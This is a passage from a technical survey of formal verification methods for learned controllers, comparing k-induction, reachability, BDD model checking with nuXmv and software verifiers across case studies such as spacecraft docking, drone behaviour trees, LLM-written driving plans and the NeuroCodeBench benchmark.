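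These errors were not isolated. Amir and colleagues let all the inputs that describe resource use vary freely and tested queues of identical jobs. Within a few seconds, whiRL 2.0 proved that DeepRM always gives "start job 2" a higher probability than "wait" for such queues, so waiting is never the most likely action, however busy the computers are. The sensible behaviour and the errors thus have the same cause, a bias towards starting job 2 that does not depend on the available resources. This proof concerns single decisions and does not use k-induction, but an engineer would probably learn more from it than from the two original counterexamples.

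### Retraining a spacecraft controller for k-induction

In 2024, Mandal and colleagues changed a controller until k-induction worked on it. Their controller steers a 12-kilogram spacecraft towards another in two dimensions, using its position and velocity. The original network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and verification was slow and failed in many regions. In one counterexample, the spacecraft started less than a metre from its target, drifted steadily away, and turned back only after many steps.

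The spacecraft did turn back, so this failure does not show that the original controller never docks. It shows that the controller can take longer to make progress than the chosen k allows. Mandal and colleagues responded with several changes:

- They reduced each hidden layer from 256 neurons to 20 and replaced its smooth activation function with ReLU, which Marabou supports.
- They removed the spacecraft's overall speed and its speed limit from the inputs, to make irregular paths less likely.
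- They rewarded progress in Manhattan distance, |x| + |y|, which a solver for linear constraints handles much more easily than straight-line distance.
- They started training runs within 5 metres of the target instead of 150.

The retrained controller flew almost directly to the target. Mandal and colleagues then checked that, within k steps, either the distance or the speed falls by at least a fixed amount, with speed also measured as a sum of absolute values. They considered positions up to 25 metres from the target along each axis and divided them into 25 regions, splitting a region further if its query timed out. They proved the property in all 71 resulting regions, with k between 1 and 12 and a median of 3. The median time was under two seconds, but the slowest region took 72 minutes. Regions near the target were the hardest to verify.

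This result shows only that the spacecraft eventually starts to move towards its target, not that it arrives. Even that conclusion requires the spacecraft to stay within the positions and speeds that Mandal and colleagues checked, because the argument applies the result repeatedly along the path. Their k-induction queries do not establish that it stays within them. Mandal and colleagues also changed the network's size, inputs, activation function and reward together, so we cannot tell from the comparison which change made the proof possible.

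They had earlier tried polar coordinates, which make the requirement much simpler because the distance to the target is a single variable, but gave up because the equations of motion became so non-linear. The spacecraft's equations are linear in Cartesian coordinates, and the Manhattan distance would have helped much less if they were not.

### Other methods on the same spacecraft

The same study describes three reachability methods that gave no guarantee. One, forward-tube reachability, starts from the initial states and repeatedly calculates a larger set that is certain to contain every state reachable after a few more steps. The proof succeeds if one of these sets fits inside the target region, but Mandal and colleagues could not find a sequence of sets that ended this way. Another, backward-tube reachability, starts from the target and looks for states that are certain to lead to it,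 but they had difficulty finding large enough sets at each step.

The third method divides the states into a grid of cells and draws an arrow from one cell to another if the spacecraft can move between them. The spacecraft must reach its target if no path through the cells leads into a loop or out of the grid. But the program kept finding loops, even with smaller cells, and every cell had a path out of the grid. These paths can be spurious for the same reason as in predicate abstraction, and a single spurious loop is enough to block a liveness proof.

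A fourth method succeeded. Mandal and colleagues summarise related work in which they trained a second network, called a neural Lyapunov barrier certificate, alongside the controller. It assigns a number V to each state, and Marabou checks these conditions:

- V is at most β in every initial state;
- V is at least α in every unsafe state, where α is greater than β;
- from any state outside the target region with V at most β, one step lowers V by at least a fixed amount.

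V also has a minimum, so it cannot fall forever, and the spacecraft must reach the target. The spacecraft never passes through an unsafe state on the way, because V stays below α. The certificate combines an inductive invariant with a ranking function. Each query covers a single step, and any counterexample Marabou finds becomes new training data. Mandal and colleagues call these results their most complete because they establish both docking and the speed limit. For this spacecraft, learning a good invariant worked better than extending k-induction over more steps.

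### Reinfier and training towards a requirement

Mandal and colleagues changed the training by hand after studying failed proofs. In 2024, Yang and colleagues automated a similar process with Reinfier and Reintrainer. Reinfier checks a policy using bounded search, k-induction or reachability analysis. Reintrainer then adjusts the rewards and continues training until Reinfier proves that the policy meets all the requirements.

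A result of "violated" gives the training program little guidance, so Reinfier also looks for the strictest version of a requirement that the policy already satisfies. Yang and colleagues call this a breakpoint and find it with a search much like whiRL 2.0's. Suppose the output should be above 0 whenever x is positive. If Reinfier can at first prove only that the output stays above −5, and then, after more training, that it stays above −2, the policy is improving. Reintrainer bases the penalty for a violation on the gap between the breakpoint and the original requirement, and on how far the state lies inside the region where the requirement applies. For requirements over several steps, it also adjusts the rewards of the earlier decisions that led to the violation.

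The evaluation of Reintrainer covered six control tasks, with two network sizes for one of them. All seven networks trained with Reintrainer satisfied their requirements. Only three did with ordinary training, and the same three did with Trainify, an earlier method that uses abstraction refinement during training. Reintrainer's policies also earned average rewards at least as high as those from ordinary training, so there was no sign that the requirements made them worse at their tasks.

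The largest of these networks, a pendulum controller, had hidden layers of 300 and 400 neurons, far more than Aurora. But its requirement, not to apply a large force near the upright position, concerns a single decision, as do the requirements for the mountain-car and cart-pole networks, which have 512 hidden neurons each. The other three tasks require the system to reach a target or stay within a safe region over many steps. The results table does not include whether k-induction or another method proved each of these, so it cannot be used to measure how far k-induction scales.

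### Counting neurons across all the steps

The size of the network alone is a poor guide to the difficulty of a query, because each step adds another copy. The following table multiplies the two for the proofs above and for two of the bounded searches by Vinzent and colleagues from the previous section:

| Query | Hidden neurons | Copies | Total ReLUs | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aurora raises its rate | 48 | 2 | 96 | a few seconds |
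| Aurora lowers its rate | 48 | 5 | 240 | about 4.5 hours |
| Spacecraft, largest k | 40 | 12 | 480 | at most 72 minutes per region |
| Six blocks, bounded search | 128 | 4 | 512 | within 12 hours |
| Racetrack, bounded search | 128 | 7 | 896 | within 12 hours |

All the totals are below 1,000. This is a rough pattern from a few studies that used different computers and time limits, but it suggests why a network of several hundred neurons can be practical to check for one decision but impractical for ten.

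Within this range, the total number of ReLUs does not predict how long a query takes. The spacecraft query had twice as many ReLUs as the longer Aurora query but took less than a third as long. One likely reason is that the spacecraft has only four state variables and each query started from a small region, which fixes many ReLUs as active or inactive. The longer Aurora query left 42 numbers free. Dividing the states into regions could help with other controllers too, but the number of regions grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of Aurora's 30 inputs would give 2³⁰, or about a billion, regions.

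These successes show that proofs of this size are possible, but they are weak evidence of how often an engineer would succeed with another controller, because the researchers chose systems that seemed suitable, narrowed the assumptions or retrained the network. Mandal and colleagues' account of their failures is valuable because, without it, the 71 successful regions would make it seem that k-induction had worked on the original problem. A better test of scale would be to train the same controller at several sizes, keep the requirement and starting region fixed, and report the time at every k, including the queries that did not finish.

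## Exact finite-state checks with NuSMV and nuXmv

In the case studies, most solvers had to reason about a separate copy of the network for every step. If a controller's inputs have only a few thousand possible combinations, a single table of its decisions can replace all these copies. nuXmv has settled safety and liveness questions about learned controllers in this form, often within seconds. It searched the state space with BDDs, an older method that is not among the four techniques compared here.

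### A drone that stops

The main example is the drone that Serbinowska and colleagues used to test BehaVerify, a tool that checks behaviour trees. These are robot controllers built from small nodes. At regular moments called ticks, the robot runs the tree from its root. The leaves test conditions or perform actions, and the nodes above them decide which leaf runs next. In the drone's tree, one leaf checks whether the drone has reached its goal. If it has, another leaf requests a new goal. Otherwise, a neural network tells the drone to move one square north, south, east or west, or to stay still.

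The 10 × 10 grid contains 22 obstacles. Serbinowska and colleagues trained two networks, each with 1,000 hidden ReLU neurons, to replace a standard route-finding algorithm. One network got every training example right, and the other had an accuracy of 0.9995. BehaVerify stored each network as a table of 10,000 rows.

The safety requirement is that the drone never enters an obstacle. The liveness requirement is

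AG(goal in an obstacle ∨ AF(drone at goal)).

AG means "at every point of every run" and AF means "on every run, eventually". The formula therefore requires the drone to reach every goal that is not inside an obstacle. It is written in computation tree logic (CTL), which distinguishes what happens on every run from what is possible on some run. Serbinowska and colleagues illustrate the difference with a drone that has no network and may move in any direction. It can always reach its goal, but it may never do so, because it could fly north and south forever.

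| | Perfect training accuracy | Accuracy of 0.9995 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing the SMV model | 0.55 s | 0.54 s |
| Drone never enters an obstacle | proved in 0.87 s | proved in 0.95 s |
| Drone always reaches its goal | proved in 9.24 s | refuted in 33.15 s |

The proofs hold for runs of any length. The BDD search checks safety by working forwards from the initial states, as Schubert and Höller's program for tree policies does. To check that the drone reaches its goal, the search works backwards, starting with the set of states in which the drone is at its goal and repeatedly adding every state whose successors are all in the set already. From any state left over when the search ends, the drone can avoid its goal forever. For the tank with level 5 as the goal, the first round adds levels 4 and 6, the second adds 3 and 7, and after ten rounds the set contains all sixteen levels.

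Because this is a BDD search, the experiment provides no evidence about how any of the four techniques would perform on the same table.

In its counterexample, the less accurate network keeps choosing an action that makes no progress, so the drone stops and never reaches its goal. Serbinowska and colleagues point out that a query about the network alone cannot simply express this failure. Staying still is a permitted output and would be harmless if something changed before the next decision. But the coordinates of the drone and its goal stay the same, so the network receives the same four numbers and gives the same answer forever. A check of single decisions cannot establish this because it omits the rule that turns one output into the next input.

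An engineer who suspected this fault could search the table for rows where the drone stays still, but that search would miss a drone that gets stuck moving east from one square and west from the next.

### Larger tables

In *Neuro-Symbolic Behavior Trees (NSBTs) and Their Verification*, Serbinowska, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2025) used nuXmv to check that a drone avoids obstacles (safety) and reaches its goal (liveness). On a small grid, both checks took a fraction of a second. On a larger grid, with 6.25 million combinations of drone and goal positions, nuXmv proved safety in 29.32 seconds, but they stopped the liveness check after an hour.

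The number of inputs is only a rough guide to the difficulty. The same study modelled five of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, with the aircraft's previous advisory determining which network gives the next one. The model therefore needs five tables. Serbinowska and colleagues restricted the inputs to small ranges of whole numbers and checked single advisories:

| Rows in each table | Building the model | Checking it |
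| --- | --- | --- |
| 16,524 | 2.63 s | 2.62 s |
| 109,989 | 20.64 s | 12.22 s |
| 456,775 | 115.27 s | stopped after 10 minutes |

The largest of these tables has less than a tenth as many rows as the table for the large grid. Serbinowska and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from five tables setting the same variable.

They also built a closed-loop version, in which nuXmv proved that two aircraft stay at least 200 feet apart. To keep the model finite and small, they rounded the positions heavily and let the system act only once every six seconds. A collision between these steps would not appear in the model, so Serbinowska and colleagues warn that the result is not evidence that ACAS Xu is correct.

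The 2025 study also compared tables with a symbolic encoding of the network's arithmetic. The symbolic version stored each number in 100 bits, 35 of them for the fraction. These are the times to build the model of the smaller grid and prove that the drone avoids obstacles:

| Neurons | Symbolic encoding | Table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 53.15 s | 0.07 s |
| 200 | 96.36 s | 0.06 s |
| 300 | 153.37 s | 0.07 s |

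Nearly all the time went into building the model, and using 140 bits instead of 100 made little difference. At 300 neurons, the symbolic encoding was about 2,000 times slower than the table, but it finished. In the head-to-head tests, nuXmv had failed to prove even policies with 32 neurons safe. The small number of inputs is a likely reason the symbolic encoding finished. Each bit of each neuron's value depends only on the four coordinates, so its BDD cannot grow much larger than a table of all their combinations, whatever the size of the network.

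A table also wastes work on inputs that never occur. *COOL-MC* (2022), a tool built on the probabilistic model checker Storm, avoids this by querying the policy only in states that the policy can reach. This helps only if there are few such states, as in the Racetrack problem. The tool can also ignore detail in an input by grouping the input's values and letting the policy take several actions in a state. The model checker then calculates best-case and worst-case results.

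### One transition per tick

A behaviour tree can visit hundreds of nodes in one tick. A simple SMV encoding uses one transition per node, so it needs a variable for the active node and another for the status of each leaf. BehaVerify normally computes the whole tick in one transition. *Formalizing Stateful Behavior Trees* (Serbinowska, Robinette and colleagues, 2024) describes this encoding, which BehaVerify's developers call fastforwarding. Values that change during the tick become `DEFINE` expressions, which add no states. For example, if one node adds 1 to x and a later node doubles it, the next value of x is 2(x + 1). Software verifiers have long used the same idea for program code.

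In 2026, Serbinowska and colleagues tested both encodings in BehaVerify on the same trees, with a limit of five minutes per check. They used one requirement in CTL and one in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes what must hold along each run:

| Nodes | CTL, one transition per tick | CTL, one per node | LTL, one transition per tick | LTL, one per node |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 71 | 0.02 s | 0.62 s | 0.38 s | 3.54 s |
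| 135 | 0.06 s | 4.62 s | 1.31 s | 35.49 s |
| 263 | 0.11 s | 53.03 s | 4.27 s | over 5 minutes |
| 519 | 0.24 s | over 5 minutes | 13.62 s | over 5 minutes |
| 2,055 | 2.24 s | over 5 minutes | 153.65 s | over 5 minutes |

At 263 nodes, changing only the encoding changed the CTL check time by a factor of about 480. Encoding the model with one transition per tick gave about 2¹⁰ possible states, compared with 2²²⁷ for one transition per node. Both encodings gave the same verdict whenever both checks finished.

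None of these trees contains a neural network, so the factor may differ for a learned controller. It is still larger than PPA's lead over the best nuXmv method on any Transport policy in the head-to-head tests, which was at most a factor of 189. A comparison of algorithms can therefore be misleading if one of them runs on a poor encoding.

The controller's design can have a similar effect. Serbinowska and colleagues recreated a hand-written drone controller in which some nodes store their state from the previous tick. nuXmv took 86.87 seconds to prove that the drone stays below its maximum height. Moving this state into shared variables cut the proof time to 0.48 seconds. nuXmv also found that the original controller could fail to respond to a critically low battery, because it resumed an unfinished manoeuvre without checking the battery again.

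### Noise around known inputs

FANNet, the 2019 study of a leukaemia classifier, made its problem finite in another way, by varying only the noise around one known sample at a time. If the noise can affect all six inputs, the ±11% range that Naseer and colleagues found safe contains 23⁶, or about 148 million, noise patterns per sample. An ordinary program could try them all on such a small network, so the study is an early demonstration of the method rather than evidence that it scales.

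Naseer and colleagues also used the counterexamples to study the network. Each time nuXmv found a noise pattern that caused a misclassification, they recorded it and searched for a new one. About 70% of the training samples belonged to one type of leukaemia, and noise was more likely to cause errors on samples of the other type. One input never had positive noise in any counterexample, which suggests that small overestimates of that measurement are harmless. However, they did not collect every counterexample, so these patterns are not proven.

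The ±11% tolerance applies only to the 32 of 34 test samples that the network already classified correctly. A new patient's sample could be misclassified even without noise. *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation* (Naseer, Hasan and Shafique, 2023) extends the approach to larger networks, including ACAS Xu, by reducing the state space and dividing the inputs into segments, but it also covers only single decisions.

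### Controllers written by language models

A neural network can also write a controller instead of acting as one. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, asked Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, how to perform driving tasks such as turning right at a traffic light. They checked each answer as follows:

1. The language model lists the steps in English.
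2. A second query rewrites the steps using ten fixed observations, such as "car from left", and four actions: stop, turn left, turn right and go straight.
3. A program turns the steps into a finite automaton with one state per step, using a method from *Automaton-Based Representations of Task Knowledge from Generative Language Models* (2022).
4. NuSMV combines the automaton with a model of the traffic and checks it against 15 driving rules written in LTL.

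NuSMV checks only an automaton with a few states, not the language model's 7 billion parameters. The proof therefore covers one set of instructions but not the model itself, which may write different instructions the next time someone prompts it.

Llama 2's original instructions for the right turn were to go forward on green, look for a car from the left, look for pedestrians on the right, and turn if there are none. NuSMV found a run in which the light turns red and a car arrives from the left while the driver is checking for pedestrians. The driver then turns in front of the car without looking left again. As with the drone, each step looks reasonable by itself, and the fault appears only when the steps run in sequence. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues argue that a person inspecting the instructions would probably miss it.

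They then used NuSMV's results to fine-tune the language model, Llama 2. In each pair of answers to the same question, they marked the one that satisfied more rules as better, and they trained the model on about 3,000 such pairs. The share of rules satisfied rose from 60% to over 90%. In a driving simulator, the new controllers also did better on all five rules for which the study reports results.

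The results of these checks depend on the traffic model and on small details of timing. In the study's mathematical definition, an observation and the action it triggers belong to the same step. But in the sample SMV code for the improved right turn, the action comes one step later, and a pedestrian may appear at any time. Read literally, this code violates the rule against turning right while a pedestrian is there, because one can appear just as the turn begins. An engineer would have to decide which timing matches the real car before relying on either result.

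Later work changes how plans are converted for the model checker. *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (2024) builds the automaton from the structure of plans written as program code. It also proves that a combination of verified plans satisfies the same specifications, so the model checker can examine each plan separately. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), a language model translates English plans directly into NuSMV models and LTL requirements. This saves work, but a translation error could let a faulty plan pass verification.

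The most recent version, *VASO* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), leaves the language models unchanged and improves a written "skill", which contains rules, a plan template and code that connects the robot's readings to the observations in the rules. NuSMV first checks whether the skill's own rule is compatible with the general safety rules. It tests the claim that no sequence of events can satisfy them all, so a counterexample shows that the rules are compatible. NuSMV then checks the plans that the skill produces, and a language model revises the skill whenever a plan breaks a rule.

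They tested the method on a wheeled robot and a quadcopter, with 11 rules and 400 plans. The optimised skills reached 97.2% compliance in the summary of results and 96.6% in a comparison with other planners. These figures are averages over rules, not the share of plans without a violation. For example, if each plan had to satisfy five rules and no plan broke more than one, 97.2% compliance would mean that 14% of the plans contained a violation.

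The quadcopter plans are also very simple to check. Each plan is a fixed list of velocities, one per second, so its automaton is a single chain. A short program could test the speed limit by reading through the list. Model checking is more useful for the wheeled robot, whose programs can react to people and obstacles.

A language model also writes the code that connects the robot's readings to the rules, and Yang, Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that errors in this unverified code can invalidate the guarantees. For example, if the code misses a person at the edge of the camera image, NuSMV could prove that the robot always stops for people even though the real robot would keep driving.

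## Software verifiers on neural network code

A proof about a model can miss errors in the code that runs, including the code of the controller itself. Software verifiers avoid the separate model by reading the program, usually in C. Here is the tank as a C program:

```
int x = 5;
while (1) {
  float y = fmaxf(0.0f, x - 5.0f);
  if (y > 0.0f) x = x - 1;
  else          x = x + 1;
  if (x == 9) reach_error();
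}
```

The verifier tries to determine whether any run can call `reach_error`. Each pass through the program's loop is one step of the closed-loop system, so the techniques from the earlier sections carry over. Bounded model checking unrolls the loop k times, and the inductive step of k-induction starts at an arbitrary pass. But x is now an ordinary integer, typically 32 bits wide, instead of a level from 0 to 15. Plain k-induction would have to rule out tanks that start more than two billion levels above 9, so in practice it needs an auxiliary invariant.

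### Four algorithms on ordinary programs

*SMT-based Software Model Checking* (Beyer and Dangl, 2016) compared four algorithms on 4,779 C programs from a verification competition: bounded model checking, k-induction, predicate abstraction and lazy abstraction with interpolants, also known as Impact. None was specialised for neural networks. When Impact finds a path to an error that no real run can follow, it uses the solver's proof to derive conditions for points along the path and attaches them directly to those points. Predicate abstraction instead adds predicates to a list and recomputes its groups of states.

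All four algorithms ran inside one program, CPAchecker, with the same C parser, the same SMT solver and the same limits of 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory. This makes the comparison fairer than one between separate tools. When PPA beat nuXmv on neural policies, for instance, both the algorithm and the solver differed, so it was unclear how much each contributed.

| Algorithm | Correct proofs (of 3,459 safe programs) | Violations found (of 1,320) | False alarms | Average time per correct result |
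| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bounded model checking | 649 | 375 | 1 | 29 s |
| k-induction | 2,116 | 366 | 1 | 79 s |
| Predicate abstraction | 2,007 | 318 | 0 | 49 s |
| Impact | 1,967 | 339 | 0 | 50 s |

None of the algorithms classified an unsafe program as safe. Bounded model checking could prove 649 programs safe because it also checked whether it had fully unrolled every loop.

Results varied widely by type of program, which the totals don't show. On Linux device drivers, k-induction did much worse than the two abstraction methods, which quickly identified many pointer operations as irrelevant to the requirement. But k-induction proved far more programs safe than the abstraction methods did in a group where each program was a single loop with complicated branching over many integer variables. Almost all the variables mattered in those programs, so the abstraction methods could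 leave little out.

A neural policy in a loop looks more like the second group, since every input usually affects every output. But k-induction's success depended on an invariant generator that computes a range for each variable, and ranges may describe a network's decisions poorly. For the tank, suppose the generator computes that x is 5 or 6 and y is 0 or 1. These ranges don't record that y is 1 exactly when x is 6, so the generator must treat filling at level 6 as possible and extend the range of x to include 7.

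The comparison also omitted IC3, which Beyer and Dangl planned to add later.

### When a proof over real numbers fails

Most network verifiers ignore the rounding in the deployed code. Suppose the tank's level can be fractional and the controller opens a drain valve by the amount

s(x) = x / (|x| + 1).

The requirement is that a higher level never gives a smaller opening. Over the real numbers this is easy to prove for x ≥ 0, because s(x) = 1 − 1/(x + 1), which grows with x. The function is called SoftSign, and Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give two inputs for which the proof fails in 32-bit floating point:

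| | x = 15 | x ≈ 15.00000286 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x + 1, exact | 16 | 16.00000286 |
| x + 1, rounded | 16 | 16.00000381 |
| s(x), exact | 0.9375 | 0.93750001 |
| s(x), computed | 0.9375 | 0.93749994 |

Floating-point numbers between 16 and 32 are twice as far apart as those between 8 and 16. The exact sum 16.00000286 falls halfway between two adjacent floating-point numbers, and the standard rounding rule rounds it up. The denominator therefore grows by more than it should, and the computed opening gets smaller as the level rises.

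A change of 0.00000006 would not matter for a physical valve. If a proof over real numbers leaves a margin larger than the total rounding error, it also holds for the code. Rounding is more dangerous when two actions have almost equal scores, or when an attacker searches for inputs where rounding changes the result.

Manino and colleagues translated networks from VNN-COMP, the competition for network verifiers, into C and retested the known counterexamples. Of 208 violated requirements, 206 were still violated, so counterexamples usually carry over between the two kinds of arithmetic, at least for these networks. The test does not show how often proofs carry over.

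### A benchmark of neural network programs

Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark of 912 C programs, for this study. Each program picks arbitrary inputs within given limits, runs a piece of neural network code once, and calls an error function if the output breaks a requirement. The benchmark includes single mathematical functions, single layers and whole networks, so even a small improvement in a verifier should show up in the results.

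Each program has a known answer, and 450 are safe while 462 are unsafe. For functions with one input, Manino and colleagues found the answer by trying every possible 32-bit number. They also built some networks so that the answer follows from the design. In one group, they turned a logical formula into a ReLU network that can produce a certain output only if the formula has a solution.

The benchmark includes 296 programs based on three controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which balance a pole on a cart, steer an aircraft back into formation and dock a spacecraft. The networks have four to eight inputs and two hidden layers of 64 to 256 ReLU neurons. Manino and colleagues confirmed the 193 violations by running the counterexamples in C. For the 103 safe programs, they had to rely on verifiers that reason over real numbers, so these answers are less certain.

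The first version of *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) had 32 networks and 607 requirements. Version 2.0 added 305 programs, mostly single layers and small synthetic networks, but no new controllers. It also corrected errors. For example, the input limits in two spacecraft programs had lost their exponents, so no input satisfied them and the requirement held trivially.

### Correct, wrong and missing verdicts

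Manino and colleagues ran eight verifiers with the settings each tool's developers chose for the 2024 software verification competition. Each run had 15 minutes of processor time, 15 GB of memory and four processor cores.

| Verifier | Correct proofs | Correct violations | Wrong verdicts | No verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 82 | 715 |
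| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the verifiers gave correct verdicts on 11% of the programs, wrong verdicts on 3% and no verdict on the rest. CBMC solved by far the most programs, but about a quarter of its definite verdicts were false alarms. PeSCo's ten errors were more dangerous because it declared unsafe programs safe. ESBMC made no errors. Manino and colleagues help develop ESBMC, but they did not change it for the study.

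Results for the two most successful tools varied widely with the type of program:

| Type of program | Programs | CBMC correct | CBMC wrong | ESBMC correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematical and activation functions | 115 | 45 | 66 | 52 |
| Single layers | 86 | 69 | 7 | 72 |
| Small synthetic networks | 380 | 177 | 48 | 38 |
| Probability density networks | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning controllers | 296 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

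CBMC was the only one of the eight verifiers to solve any of the controller programs. All 80 of its verdicts on them were correct. This is unlikely to be luck, since answering "unsafe" every time would be right for only 65% of these programs. Most of the 80 verdicts probably report violations, as most of CBMC's correct verdicts did overall.

These results cannot be used to rank the four model checking techniques, because the tools also differ in their parsers, solvers and support for C. The programs would also be a poor test of k-induction or IC3. Every loop in a single network call has a fixed length, so a bounded search can prove a property by unrolling them all, and an invariant over many steps adds little.

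### Why the verifiers stop so early

A C program computes a layer with loops over its weights. The example policy from earlier sections, with four inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons, needs 4,672 multiplications per decision. A bounded checker unrolls the loops, so its formula includes every multiplication. If the checker then translates the arithmetic into true/false variables, each multiplication of two 32-bit floating-point numbers involves 24 × 24 = 576 products of single bits, or about 2.7 million for the whole policy. The solver can simplify many of these products because the weights are fixed, but the formula must also describe the additions and the rounding.

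ESBMC reached its limit on much smaller networks. Among those built from logical formulas, it solved every program with five inputs (15 to 40 hidden neurons), but only four with eight inputs and none with more than eight. On networks with more than about 6,000 weights and constants, its memory use dropped to almost nothing. Manino and colleagues think ESBMC ran out of time while still unrolling the program, before the SMT solver started.

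Floating-point arithmetic also rules out some shortcuts. Solvers such as Marabou rely on a ReLU network being exactly linear as long as no neuron switches between active and inactive, but with rounding it is only approximately linear. A verifier that analyzes the exact code cannot reorder a sum to simplify it, because the order can change the result. Manino and colleagues plan to adapt the bounding methods of network verifiers to floating-point code.

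A different problem affects the benchmark's 180 programs that call mathematical functions, such as tanh or exp, from C's standard library. The 1999 C standard, which Manino and colleagues use as their example, leaves the accuracy of these functions to each implementation, so the same program can give different results on different computers. Some verifiers reject such programs. CBMC instead treats the result of most library calls as an arbitrary number, sometimes within a sensible range. A verifier that allows tanh(0) to be 5 can report a violation that no computer would produce.

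Manino and colleagues tried to fix this by adding the source code of the functions to each program. With the MUSL library, CBMC's false alarms fell from 121 to 25, while its correct verdicts fell only from 371 to 354. Pinaka's false alarms fell from 82 to 5, and its correct verdicts rose from 115 to 123. The other tools benefited less or not at all. CPAchecker, for example, gained nine correct verdicts but also 17 false alarms. Manino and colleagues call the overall improvement minor, which is fair for the number of programs solved, but a user of CBMC or Pinaka would notice the drop in false alarms.

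The ReLU controllers call none of these functions, so missing library support cannot explain the failures on them. CBMC also reported 24 false alarms without library calls, on the ReLU networks built from logical formulas. When Manino and colleagues ran the networks on the reported inputs, the outputs met the requirement.

### Neural networks in the software verification competition

The annual software verification competition, SV-COMP, included neural network programs in 2025 and 2026. Its *Benchmark Verification Tasks* for both years place them in the category for floating-point code, which also contains other numerical programs. The competition publishes one score for the whole category.

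SV-COMP awards two points for a correct proof and one for a correctly reported violation, and deducts 16 for a false alarm and 32 for a false proof (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*). In the floating-point category of SV-COMP (2026), ESBMC's k-induction version had the highest score, 1,009 out of a possible 2,371. CPAchecker scored 824, and CBMC, which no longer has a team supporting it in the competition, scored −785. The negative score fits CBMC's many false alarms in the study by Manino and colleagues, though some of the penalties may have come from the category's other programs.

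A score for neural networks cannot be calculated from these figures. Manino and colleagues report that NeuroCodeBench 2.0 joined the competition in 2026, but the category contains 429 unsafe programs, fewer than the 462 in their benchmark. The competition therefore cannot have used the whole benchmark in this category with its answers unchanged.

Manino and colleagues provide clearer evidence of progress by running each year's competition version of ESBMC on all 912 programs:

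| Competition year | Correct verdicts | False proofs | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 436 | 210 | 85 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 | 0 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 | 0 |

A surge in "safe" verdicts in the 2022 and 2023 versions was traced to a faulty implementation of k-induction, which nobody noticed until the first NeuroCodeBench appeared. Many of the 436 correct verdicts from 2023 may therefore have been right by accident. k-induction itself is sound, but an engineer who relied on those versions could have received a false proof of safety. It is sensible to test a verifier on programs with known answers before trusting it with a controller.

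Neither NeuroCodeBench nor the 2016 comparison tests a trained policy in a closed loop. All the NeuroCodeBench results concern a single call of a network, even for the reinforcement learning controllers. Some of its synthetic networks feed their output back into themselves for up to four rounds, but they have no environment. The programs in the 2016 comparison contain loops that run for many steps, but that comparison was not about learned controllers.

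Such a test would be easy to write in C, with the network call and a few lines for the environment inside a loop, as in the tank program. It would be much harder to verify, because each further decision adds another copy of the network. Seven of the eight verifiers solved none of the programs in which a controller of about this size makes just one decision, so they would probably solve few, if any, with 20 decisions at the same settings.
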